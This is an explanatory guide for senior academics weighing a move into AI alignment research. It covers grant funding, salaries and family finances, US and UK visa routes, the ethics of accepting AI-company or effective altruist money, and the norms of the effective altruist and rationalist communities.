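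In the United States, federal grants have become less predictable. In February 2025 the National Institutes of Health announced a 15% limit on indirect costs, and other agencies followed. The National Science Foundation announced its own limit that May, and a judge struck it down about seven weeks after universities sued, according to the vendor Granted AI (2026). Congress blocked the limit in its 2026 spending bills. The administration dropped its court case but asked for a limit again in its 2027 budget, according to the Brennan Center's *The Cost of the Trump Administration's Attacks on Research Funding* (2026).

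If a 15% limit on federal overheads took effect, Duke's $161,000 federal grant would shrink to $115,000, only $5,000 more than Coefficient Giving would pay. A dean would then have less reason to prefer federal grants, but would also have less federal money to subsidise grants from other funders. Accepting low overheads also carries a political risk. Azoulay says supporters of the federal limit argue that if universities can accept 15% from foundations, they can accept it from the government.

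In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed new rules for federal grants. NAICU's *Proposed OMB Rules Would Have Wide-Ranging Effects on Federal Grantmaking* explains that the rules would not change the negotiated rates. But COGR, AAU and APLU (2026), three associations of research institutions, warn that universities would still recover less. In most cases, grants could pay for journal fees or conference travel only with specific approval.

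The proposal would affect job security more, for someone choosing between funders. An agency could end a grant if it decided that this was in its own interest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). A three-year federal grant might then be no safer than three one-year gifts from a foundation.

Congress has barred the budget office from finalising the rule before 11 December 2026. Knott (2026) reports in *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* that several agencies have tried to adopt parts of it anyway. The NSF has since removed from its own draft the provisions that rested only on the proposed rule, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), an appeal by AIBS, a biologists' organisation that opposes the rule.

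There may also be fewer federal grants to apply for. The Brennan Center found that in 2025 the NSF spent more of its budget paying for multi-year grants up front and funded fewer new ones than usual. In April 2026 the NSF closed a social science directorate, which could especially affect economists and psychologists, who may have no other grant to turn to if they decline a short alignment grant.

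### Ways around the mismatch

Large grants to research centres solve much of the timing problem. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $11 million over five years to Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. Five years is long enough for a typical doctoral student to finish. An established outsider is unlikely to win such a grant alone, but could share a student with a centre that has such funding. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call also offered start-up money for new academic laboratories, but only to new faculty members and people looking for a faculty job, so a long-serving professor who isn't changing jobs wouldn't qualify.

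Teaching buy-outs suit short grants well, because the professor needs the time for only a term or two. If a department charges $20,000 to replace a professor on one course, a $100,000 grant could pay for two courses and leave $60,000 for research. But the department has to find someone who can teach the course, which is easier for introductory statistics than for a specialised graduate class. Some funders may prefer to pay for students or computing.

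A fiscal sponsor is a non-profit that receives a grant for someone who can't receive it directly. It handles the accounts and usually takes a fee. The Cooperative AI Foundation's joint call requires independent researchers to find a sponsor or join an eligible non-profit before they can receive money. Sponsorship is useful for a scientist who has resigned or retired. A professor still employed by a university would need its permission to do the work, and might lose access to its students and equipment for the project.

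An endowed post lasts much longer. The donor gives the university a large sum to invest, and the university spends part of the return each year. If it spends 4% of the endowment annually, a post that costs $250,000 a year needs $6.25 million. A dean may welcome the gift, particularly if it covers a salary the university was already paying. But the same $6.25 million would pay for 15 grants the size of Waterloo's, and the donor couldn't easily take the money back if the professor lost interest in alignment. Donors who expect AI to transform the world within a few years also have little reason to pay for a post that could last a century.

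## What does the move mean for pay, location and visas?

A professor who studies alignment on a grant keeps the same employer and usually the same home. Taking a job at a company, non-profit or government institute can change a family's income, city and right to live in the country. AI companies pay far more than universities, but many other alignment jobs and fellowships pay less than a senior academic earns.

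### What each route pays

Anthropic's March 2026 job posting, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, offered $350,000 to $500,000 a year in San Francisco. The company's earlier listing, *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, from around the start of 2025, offered £230,000 to £515,000 plus equity.

Many outsiders would not qualify for these jobs. The older listing asked for significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering. In 2024 Anthropic said pay within the range depended partly on past work, relevant education, and performance in interviews or a work trial. A psychologist with 20 years of experience might start near the bottom of that range, or be hired for a different job with a different pay range.

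At American research universities, full professors of mathematics or psychology often earn $130,000 to $200,000. Economists often earn more than $200,000, partly because banks and technology companies also want to hire them. British professors typically earn around £100,000. The gap between academic and AI company pay is much smaller for professors than for PhD students. Transformer reports that the average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Anthropic's minimum of $350,000 is about twice the salary of a mathematician on $170,000.

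Pay at non-profits varies widely. METR competes with frontier labs for staff and has advertised research salaries above $250,000, while many smaller organisations pay less than a senior professor earns. In government, the UK AI Security Institute advertised salaries of £65,000 to £145,000 for most recruits in 2025, so a British professor might get a pay rise there. An American economist could take a pay cut at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, because the standard federal pay scale was capped at $195,200 that year.

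Anthropic's four-month research fellowship has paid $3,850 a week, slightly more than the weekly pay of a professor earning $170,000 a year. MATS has paid about $15,000 for 12 weeks, or $1,250 a week. Many American universities pay professors for nine months of work and let them earn money elsewhere in the summer, so even the MATS stipend can be extra income. It would be a large pay cut for someone who had to resign to take it.

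### A professor with a family

The table gives illustrative figures for a 45-year-old mathematics professor at a state university in the American Midwest, with a partner and two children at school. The professor earns $160,000, the partner earns $70,000, and their house costs $24,000 a year. In the Bay Area they would rent a family home for $6,000 a month and rent out their own house for enough to cover its costs. The partner would earn nothing in the first year there. The assumed tax rate is 25% of income in the first two cases and 30% in the third.

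| First year | Stay at the university | Bay Area non-profit | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's salary | $160,000 | $180,000 | $350,000 |
| Partner's salary | $70,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Tax | −$57,500 | −$45,000 | −$105,000 |
| Housing | −$24,000 | −$72,000 | −$72,000 |
| Employer's pension contribution | $16,000 | $7,200 | $14,000 |
| Left over, including pension | $164,500 | $70,200 | $187,000 |

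The company pays the professor $190,000 more than the university, but the family ends up only $22,500 better off. The non-profit also pays more than the university, but the family has less than half as much left over as they would at home. If the partner finds another $70,000 job in the second year, the family would have $236,000 left over with the company and $122,700 with the non-profit, which is still well below what they would have at home.

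Job security can matter more than any of this. If the company job ended after two years and the professor needed a year to find another, the family would gain about $94,000 over the first two years compared with staying. In the third year, with only the partner's salary and the same rent, it would be about $184,000 worse off than at home, almost twice the earlier gain. Leave from the university would remove most of this risk. Equity could also change the result, since it might be worth more than the salary or nothing.

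Leaving a university can mean a smaller or larger employer pension contribution. Most older British universities contribute 14.5% of salary, or £14,500 on a salary of £100,000, to a scheme that guarantees an income for life based on part of a professor's pay. In 2024, Anthropic offered British staff matching pension contributions of 4%, or £9,200 on a salary of £230,000. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute join the civil service scheme, and in 2025 the institute advertised an employer contribution of nearly 29% of base salary.

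At least three of the professionals interviewed in 2026 about entering AI safety had accepted the financial risk and left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. A career break may do more harm in research than in the fields most of them came from.

### Why location matters

Transformer describes the field as highly concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. People who have already moved there can change employers without moving their families again, but the concentration is a serious obstacle for someone with a good job in Melbourne or Chicago.

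Academic couples call the difficulty of finding two posts in the same place the "two-body problem". A couple who have solved it would have to solve it again if they moved, and a partner who is a doctor or lawyer may need a new licence. A family with children close to important exams may also wait a few years, which is a long time for anyone who thinks the danger from AI is near.

Even applying can be harder from far away. One of the professionals interviewed in 2026 said that in-person work tests lasting several days create problems with travel, visas and time away from existing commitments. A three-day trial in Berkeley could make an Australian professor miss a week of teaching. Visitors to the United States can normally attend a job interview but can't do paid work, so an employer who wants a paid trial may have to run it remotely.

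Remote jobs exist, but applicants should check the latest terms. In March 2025 Anthropic described its alignment research job as remote-friendly with some travel, and listed San Francisco, Seattle and New York. The March 2026 posting listed only San Francisco. This is one job at one company, so the change may not reflect a wider trend. The older listing with a salary in sterling required at least 25% of working time in the office, which someone might manage by travelling for one week a month.

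Theorists have the best chance of staying where they are, as Scott Aaronson mostly did while he worked for OpenAI. Researchers may also be able to combine alignment work with a university post in smaller centres such as Montreal and Toronto.

### Working in the United States

Most American employers hiring a scientist from abroad consider the H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers. Pavithran's *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order* puts the usual fees at about $2,000 to $5,000. In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for certain new applications. The order applies only to petitions filed after it took effect on 21 September, according to the State Department's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*.

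The order mainly affected people abroad without a valid H-1B visa, and generally did not apply to foreign students already in the country or to standard renewals. Universities had no general exemption, and the American Association of University Professors joined a lawsuit against the fee. The government could make exceptions in the national interest, but according to guidance quoted by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, these would be "extraordinarily rare" and would require that no American worker was available for the job.

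Courts have since blocked the fee. A judge in Washington, D.C. had upheld the president's authority to impose it (National Law Review, *H-1B Program Update*, 2026), but in June 2026 a Massachusetts judge struck it down as an unlawful tax. In July, an appeals court refused to put that ruling on hold (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). Trump extended the order for another year on 18 September, and a California judge blocked the government from enforcing it on 30 September. The Justice Action Center, which represents the plaintiffs in the California case, says the fee is not in effect while the litigation continues.

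For now, an employer can hire someone without paying the $100,000 fee, but a higher court could bring it back. A company that pays $350,000 a year might accept that risk, but for a non-profit that pays $120,000, the fee would be almost another year's salary.

The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) also proposes a permanent fee of $103,265 for petitions that count towards the annual limit on new H-1B visas. Universities, their affiliated non-profits, and non-profit and government research organisations are exempt from that limit, so they would avoid the fee. An alignment non-profit that mainly does research might qualify for the exemption, but one that mainly campaigns for new laws probably would not.

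Employers subject to the visa limit also have to enter a lottery. It now favours higher wages, which gives AI companies an advantage over non-profits that don't qualify as research organisations. The lottery can also stop foreign professors who are already in the United States from moving to a company. Their university visas did not count towards the limit, so they normally have to go through the lottery first. They can avoid this by keeping a part-time university job while working for the company, which has to file a separate petition.

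Researchers with a strong record may do better with an O-1A visa, which is for people of extraordinary ability. It has no annual limit, and the 2025 order did not cover it (Jackson Lewis, *President Trump Signs Proclamation Requiring $100,000 Fee For H-1B Holders*, 2025). Applicants need a major international award or at least three of eight kinds of evidence, such as scholarly articles, reviewing other people's work, important original contributions and a high salary. Many full professors could provide three, but officials then judge the record as a whole.

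The partner of someone on an O-1A can't work on the accompanying family visa, so in the example above, the partner's income might stay at zero after the first year. A green card under the EB-1A category, which has a similar test of extraordinary ability, lets both partners work and doesn't require a job offer. But people born in India or China may wait years for one.

A university or another approved host can sponsor a researcher on a J-1 exchange visa for a semester or a sabbatical. The visitor's partner can apply for permission to work. Some J-1 visitors must spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B or a green card, so anyone who might want to stay should check whether this applies to them before accepting.

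### Working in Britain

The British Global Talent visa suits many established researchers better than its American equivalents. It doesn't tie them to one employer, and their partner can work. Most scientists first need an endorsement from a body such as the Royal Society or the British Academy, but people with an eligible senior appointment at a university or research institute can use a faster route.

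The visa can be expensive for a family. At 2025 rates, each person paid £766, plus an annual health charge of £1,035 for an adult or £776 for a child. Unless an employer covered it, a couple with two children coming for three years would have had to pay £13,930 before arriving, made up of £3,064 for visas and £10,866 in health charges. That is a minor expense for someone joining a company on £230,000, but it could use up most of a short fellowship's stipend.

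### When the record is in another field

Changing fields can weaken an otherwise strong visa application. An O-1A applicant must intend to continue working in their area of extraordinary ability, and the EB-1A has a similar condition. An auction theorist who will design incentives for AI systems can reasonably call that economics, but a geometer who will run experiments on language models would find it harder to show that the work continues their field, even with a major prize in geometry. A joint paper on alignment, or letters explaining why the new job needs a geometer, could help connect the job to geometry.

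The Global Talent visa is more flexible, because a mathematician can get it for achievements in mathematics and then take a job in alignment. But holders who want to extend it or settle permanently have to show earnings linked to the field in which they were endorsed.

The H-1B requires a job that needs a specialised degree and an applicant with a suitable one, but it doesn't require acclaim in any field. A mathematics doctorate may be enough for a research job in alignment. For a mid-career scientist without major prizes, the most practical American option may therefore be an H-1B at a university or a non-profit research organisation. These employers are exempt from the lottery and would be exempt from the proposed fee, but they usually pay much less than companies.

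## Should an academic take money from AI companies or effective altruist donors?

Scientists who can't move to another city or change their visa may still be able to work on alignment in their current jobs if someone funds the research. The money often comes from an AI company or a donor with ties to effective altruism, and some academics think accepting it would be wrong. They worry that the money biases results, makes AI companies look more responsible than they are, lets a few donors choose the field's questions, and ties researchers to whatever the donor does next.

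Nobody seems to have measured whether funding changes the findings of alignment research. The evidence on funding's effects comes mostly from research on medicine, tobacco and social media, and it applies to some kinds of alignment work better than others.

### Does the money bias results?

The best measurements of how results differ with funding are from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would.

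The usual flaws in study design didn't explain this gap. Sponsored studies were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment. But a company can get a flattering result from a well-run trial by choosing a weak comparison, such as too low a dose of a rival drug. Similarly, an AI company could pay for a careful test that tries only weak attacks on a safeguard.

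*Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* appears to be an exception. This review of 67 trials of infant formula with added probiotics or similar ingredients found no significant link between a trial's funder and its conclusion. But 80% of the company-funded trials (32 of 40) reached a positive conclusion, compared with 64% of those with other funders (7 of 11). The ratio of 1.26 is close to Cochrane's figures, and 11 trials are too few to rule out an effect of this size.

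The tobacco industry's record is much worse. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* examined 106 reviews, of which 39 concluded that passive smoking was harmless. Authors with ties to tobacco companies wrote 29 of those. After adjusting for the quality of the reviews and other differences, the odds of reaching that conclusion were 88 times as high for authors with such ties (plausibly anywhere from 16 to 477 times). The money may not have changed anyone's mind, since tobacco companies looked for scientists who already agreed with them.

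In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compare technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They examined the funding of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto who had published on AI ethics. Of the 33 whose funding they could trace, 19 had received grants or awards from large technology companies, and 32 had some financial tie, which could be as slight as an old internship. They could not trace the funding of another 16, so the true shares may be lower.

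These figures measure how common the ties are and don't show whether they changed anyone's findings. Abdalla and Abdalla call the tobacco analogy imperfect, partly because most people think technology companies have done more good than harm. They chose it partly to provoke a gut reaction, after well-meaning colleagues insisted that peer review was enough protection.

Funding is least likely to bias a complexity theorist's results, because anyone can check a proof. A psychologist deciding whether a model "deceived" someone relies much more on judgement. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that researchers know less about the effects of company money on basic science than on clinical trials. Most alignment research is closer to basic science.

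Effective altruist donors usually have no product to defend, but many believe that AI is dangerous. The critics who compared studies of scheming with ape-language research warned that researchers who worry about AI may be too ready to see "rogue" behaviour in it. Donor funding could therefore bias research towards alarming results, and company funding towards reassuring ones.

### Does it make companies look responsible?

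Even sound research can help a funder's reputation. In the 1950s American tobacco companies set up what became the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 it could boast of spending more than $130 million and supporting nearly 2,600 scientific papers. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi over harm from cigarettes, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools the council had supported.

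Critics accuse AI companies of safety-washing. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes this as company leaders warning that powerful AI could be catastrophic, then reassuring the public that their own safety research will produce a benevolent version. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that these leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more.

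Alexander's reply is convincing evidence that the warnings are sincere. But sincere companies can also benefit from a professor's reputation, and a Fields medallist's helps them more than a little-known statistician's.

Taking a company's money is harder to justify if the company can suppress bad news. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that staff avoided some projects because they expected the company to block publication. A former researcher there also described a "much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. The article gives no response from OpenAI. Jacob Hilton, who worked there from 2018 to 2023, remembered being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, though he suspected this had become harder.

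These accounts describe employees, and a professor with a company grant may face no such review. The contract should specify whether the review applies, especially if the professor will write papers with company staff.

### Who chooses the questions?

A funder can shape a field without changing anyone's results. The tobacco industry's research council shifted money from research on the effects of smoking to the basic science of cancer. Much of that research was useful, but it didn't threaten cigarette sales.

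Social media research may be the closest parallel to alignment, because its researchers depend on companies for data, much as alignment researchers depend on AI companies for access to unreleased models. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues studied 295 papers in leading journals for *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026). Authors with company ties were especially common in research on how people share misinformation and rare in research on platform dynamics. This fits the worry that companies steer attention towards users' behaviour and away from their own products, although the study can't prove that funding caused the pattern.

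A similar drift in alignment might produce many papers on making models follow instructions and few on whether a company should delay its next model. Companies have good commercial reasons to pay for the first kind, but the second could cost them a lot.

The concern about effective altruist donors is that too much depends on a few people's judgement. Transformer reports that a small, close group of these donors funds many of the programmes that train alignment researchers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in one kind of interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Others consider that research important, but if Hendrycks is right, many researchers have spent years on misguided work because of a few people's mistake.

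Government agencies also choose which topics to fund, so a donor's preferences are no reason to refuse a grant. The stronger objection is that the money comes from only a few donors, while alignment has no agreed method and needs funders who disagree with one another. Tenured outsiders can help because they already have a salary and can turn down a topic they think is a mistake, which a young researcher living on grants may not feel able to do.

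### What happened to FTX's grantees?

Recipients can also suffer for what a donor did without their knowledge. In February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the Future Fund, funded mainly by FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) reports that the fund aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments. University-linked projects received more than $13 million.

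AI safety was one of the fund's main interests, though these figures don't show its share. FTX's philanthropy gave $5 million to Ought, a non-profit that wanted to use AI to improve human reasoning, and supported many independent safety researchers. Cointelegraph's *FTX probes $6.5M in payments to AI safety group amid clawback crusade* reports that Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety received $6.5 million from FTX.

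FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The staff of its Future Fund resigned the same day and warned that the fund would probably not honour its commitments. Korbinian Kettnaker had just begun a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge and was relying on a $158,000 grant from the fund, which had not yet paid him. His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding, but he couldn't, and he left on 1 February.

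People who had already received money from FTX might have to return it. American bankruptcy law let FTX's new managers try to recover some earlier payments, most easily those made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing. A lawyer told Howcroft that about a dozen people who had received between $100,000 and $2 million had contacted him, though none of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand by April 2023.

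BERI, a non-profit that supports university research on existential risk, returned all of its FTX funds in a settlement. Effective Ventures US, a charity that had passed some of its FTX money on to others, also settled. A commenter on *habryka's quick takes*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that, according to the court papers, suing many of the smaller recipients would have cost more than it was worth.

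The two-year deadline for suing to recover FTX money passed in November 2024. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* advised that most recipients who had not been sued were probably safe, unless they had agreed to extend the deadline. One recipient in New Zealand was less sure, because the law there allows six years.

The legal deadline didn't settle whether people should keep the money. In *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, a freelance researcher writes that she had about $6,000 left from $33,000 in grants. She argued that people should keep what they had already earned or spent in good faith, but that doing new work with stolen money would reward the theft. She tried for months to return the $6,000, but FTX's estate never replied, so she planned to give it to a food charity. A commenter thought charities had a stronger duty than individuals to repay money they had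 already spent, because a charity that spends stolen money on its own cause has lost nothing.

A professor could hardly have uncovered a fraud that professional investors had missed. The case is also a weak reason to think that other effective altruist donors are dishonest. AI companies raise a different problem because the most controversial thing they do is their ordinary business. A scientist who thinks frontier AI could kill everyone, and who takes an AI company's money, can't later claim not to have known what the company was building.

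### Is it better to work inside or outside a company?

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, argues in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that many safety researchers should no longer work for these companies. He thinks their safety work isn't doing enough to slow a dangerous race, partly because it can conflict with releasing the next model. He also recalls playing down the danger for years because he wanted to keep doing research he loved. People can evidently play down the danger without a company paying them, but a high salary is unlikely to help them judge it fairly.

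Bengio also wants people to join organisations such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. LawZero has CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

The best argument for working inside an AI company is access to unreleased models and internal records. Bengio accepts that employees have far more information and resources than the public. Another argument is that if careful people leave, less careful people will replace them. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes former colleagues who feel trapped by this. They fear that staying could make them part of an enormous harm, but they don't expect the AI race to stop if they go. Benton left for METR because he thinks companies won't restrain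 themselves while outsiders can't see what they are doing.

The argument that someone less concerned about safety would otherwise take the job is weaker for an economist who hasn't joined yet, because the company would probably hire someone else who cares about safety, and the economist could do useful work elsewhere. They should ask what they could do at the company that they couldn't do at a university or METR.

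### Do better terms solve the problem?

A grant without conditions would let the researcher publish without the company's approval and keep the money even if the results embarrassed the company. This deals with direct interference, but the company still chooses whom to fund, and the researcher may still hope for another grant.

Disclosing company ties helps readers judge research, but authors don't always do it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that 49% of the social media papers had a company tie recent enough for the journal's rules to cover, but only 20% gave any sign of one. These ties included past collaboration with company employees, which some authors may not have thought of as a conflict. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes a more worrying case, in which five of the 17 authors of an article on AI policy had undisclosed links to companies that regulation might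 affect. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) suggests that journalists should routinely ask scientists about company funding.

But disclosure doesn't remove the bias. Readers who learn that a company paid for a study still don't know how much to discount its findings. Abdalla and Abdalla would prefer to end most financial ties between companies and the academics who study them.

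Mixing company money with other sources may reduce the bias a little. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of trials funded only by companies favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. But 80% is still very high, and companies may have funded the most promising products without other funders, which would also help explain the gap.

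A government body can also act as an intermediary between AI companies and researchers. OpenAI provided £5.6 million for the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, about a fifth of its funding. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contribute, alongside public bodies and philanthropists. The institute assessed every application for qualities such as relevance and feasibility, then invited 101 full proposals. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed those proposals.

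This arrangement is much better than a grant directly from OpenAI. A researcher who embarrasses the company doesn't have to ask it for the next grant, and a blind spot would shape the whole programme only if several funders shared it. But the announcement doesn't say whether funders can influence the topics or see the proposals, so applicants should ask. The institute also advertises priority access to leading models, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that make them. OpenAI still benefits from being associated with professors from Yale, MIT and Stanford.

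One of the project's grants went to LawZero, so Bengio's organisation has accepted money from a fund that OpenAI and Anthropic support. This is consistent with his letter, which asked people to leave their jobs at frontier labs and did not ask anyone to refuse grants.

### Who refuses, and what does it cost?

Academics who took this money are easier to find than those who refused it, because funders announce grants and few academics announce turning one down. Eva Silverstein, a theoretical physicist at Stanford, shares an Alignment Project grant with Surya Ganguli to make AI training more predictable. The University of Toronto and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign have accepted grants from the Frontier Model Forum's company-backed safety fund. The announcements describe the research but don't give the recipients' reasons for accepting the money.

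Iso, Matsuo and colleagues (2018) announced in *New Policy of the Journal of Epidemiology* that the Japanese journal would no longer consider research funded by tobacco companies. They argued that the association behind the journal had a duty to prevent illness and death from smoking.

This reasoning applies only partly to alignment. Tobacco companies had no interest in research that would persuade people to stop smoking, whereas AI companies want models that do what people intend. Abdalla and Abdalla also concede that critical research on technology companies is nearly impossible unless the companies grant access to their systems. The tobacco example is more relevant to a political scientist studying whether governments should restrict AI companies, who would have good reason to refuse their money.

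A tenured theorist who needs only time and paper can easily refuse this money, but refusing can end a project for an experimenter who needs to hire a postdoc. This is particularly true in the United States, where Physics Today (2026) reports that more scientists are applying to philanthropies as federal funding becomes less reliable. One scientist's refusal does little to change a company's behaviour, since the company can fund somebody else. A journal or department that refuses has more influence, but its decision also affects colleagues who may have no other way to pay for their work.

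## How do effective altruist and rationalist norms strike academics?

Scientists willing to take a donor's money may still feel out of place among the others it funds. Effective altruists and rationalists are only part of the alignment field, but they shaped its habits when few others were interested. Naomi Saphra, who works on interpretability, told Transformer that academics saw the community much as they would someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Nobody seems to have surveyed established researchers outside machine learning about these habits, so the evidence comes mostly from AI researchers, critics of the community and its own members.

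### Numbers, first principles and credentials

Rationalists like to put numbers on their beliefs. Instead of calling an event likely, they might give it a probability of 70%, and they hope that about 70% of such events happen. One way to keep track is the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Someone who believes p but says q expects a score of

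p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

This is lowest when q = p, so exaggerating doesn't pay.

A statistician may enjoy having effective altruist and rationalist colleagues who state their beliefs as numerical probabilities. But a score for forecasting accuracy is informative only after many forecasts of events whose outcomes everyone can see, so it can't test anyone's estimate of the probability of human extinction.

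Members of the community also like to work questions out from basic assumptions, sometimes before reading what others have written. This may suit mathematicians and philosophers, but it may put off a biologist who has seen many elegant arguments fail in the laboratory. Relying too much on theoretical argument was one of the mistakes named most often by the 17 AI safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024).

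Some conclusions put academics off before they read the reasoning behind them. One LessWrong idea is that AIs might make decisions based on what other, imagined AIs would do. David Krueger wrote that such claims lead some established researchers to place LessWrong users at "the peak of 'mount stupid'", where people know little and are very confident. A game theorist might find this idea less strange, since players in game theory often have to imagine each other's reasoning.

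Degrees and titles count for little in these discussions. A chemist can challenge a leading alignment researcher's post and may get an answer the same day. But an economics professor may find that 20 years of experience gets their views no extra attention, even when the subject is economics. Some insiders also find this frustrating. A technical AI safety researcher who gives AI a more than 10% chance of killing everyone wrote *Against EA community received wisdom on practical sociological questions*. The post blames "rot" in the community on wrong answers to questions such as how much experience matters and how much peer review helps.

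### Extreme scenarios and moral careers

In many departments, colleagues would find it odd if a physicist brought up human extinction over lunch. Shazeda Ahmed, who has studied the AI safety community, said on the philosophy podcast Overthink (transcript on Podchaser) that many people seemed to want a place to discuss such ideas seriously and without stigma. Finding one can be a great relief to someone who has worried privately for years.

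The same openness extends to subjects that others find offensive. LessWrong hosts posts about "techno-eugenics", according to Transformer. A disabled scientist may not want to treat the subject as an interesting hypothetical, or to work with people who do.

Effective altruists also treat the choice of a career as a moral question. 80,000 Hours compares problems by their importance, how easily people can make progress on them, and how neglected they are. The usual version of this framework multiplies three ratios:

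(good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person)

The middle terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra person. Neglect matters because one more researcher enlarges a field of 300 by 0.33%, but a field of 30,000 by only 0.0033%.

The effective altruist idea that people should choose research by how much good it will do may inspire a scientist who wants to be useful, but a scholar of medieval law may take it to mean that their life's work was a mistake. Universities let scholars follow their curiosity partly because nobody can reliably predict which research will be useful. Number theory, for example, had few practical uses for centuries before cryptographers needed it. Ahmed points out that AI safety has attracted so much money that it is no longer neglected, which weakens one of the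 original arguments for choosing it.

### Friends, housemates and colleagues

Transformer reports that nearly every AI safety researcher in the Bay Area has close friends or lovers in their own office or at a frontier lab. Some live with, date and socialise online with other members of the community and nobody else. A 24-year-old who moves to Berkeley can make friends immediately, but a professor whose family and friends are elsewhere gains much less from the community and may miss conversations that colleagues have at dinner.

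These ties can also create conflicts of interest, or the appearance of them. Transformer's examples include a marriage between a senior official at the American government institute and an adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled such conflicts in good faith, and academics often marry each other too. But public research funders usually have formal rules about who may review whose proposal, and a scientist used to those rules may be uneasy relying on good faith.

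In 2023 TIME reported seven women's allegations of sexual misconduct by men in the effective altruism movement. The Centre for Effective Altruism replied that it had already banned some of the accused, and that it was hard to tell how much of the problem was specific to the movement. Universities have had many such cases too, but reporting a colleague is especially hard when that person is also one's housemate or a friend of one's funder.

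Defenders of close ties say such ties save time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to message someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. This helps a small team in a hurry, though people don't need to live together to work quickly. But relying on existing contacts puts outsiders at a disadvantage, and friends who have read the same posts may overlook the same mistake.

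### How the community forms and checks its beliefs

The most detailed study of these habits is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2023). It covers the community's web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the activities that build the community and those that produce its knowledge reinforce each other.

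They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads books about superintelligence, and decides to work on AI risk. After taking a job building language models, the student spends evenings reading research on the community's forums. By then, the student's worries, career plan and reading have all come from the same network. A person in this position who changed their mind could lose many friends as well as a job.

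But economists also train, hire and befriend each other. Ahmed and colleagues chose to study one community without examining others in depth, so they can't show that this community is more closed than economics.

Critics of the community's ideas say it holds them to a higher standard. *Democratising Risk*, a post by academics who had criticised research on existential risk, says their claims faced an "unbelievably high" burden of proof compared with less political papers. This is hard to check without seeing how reviewers treated the other papers.

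The 17 experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* also named insularity and too little independent thought among the field's mistakes, but they reached no consensus. Some blamed the field for supporting leading AI companies, while others thought it had been wrong to call for a pause in AI development. Their disagreement about strategy shows that they aren't simply repeating one another, though they may still share unquestioned assumptions.

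### Why AI safety and AI ethics rarely meet

Many social scientists and humanists first encounter research on AI through AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how separately AI ethics and AI safety researchers work. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two of the selected papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. The 1% of authors with the most connections lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two fields.

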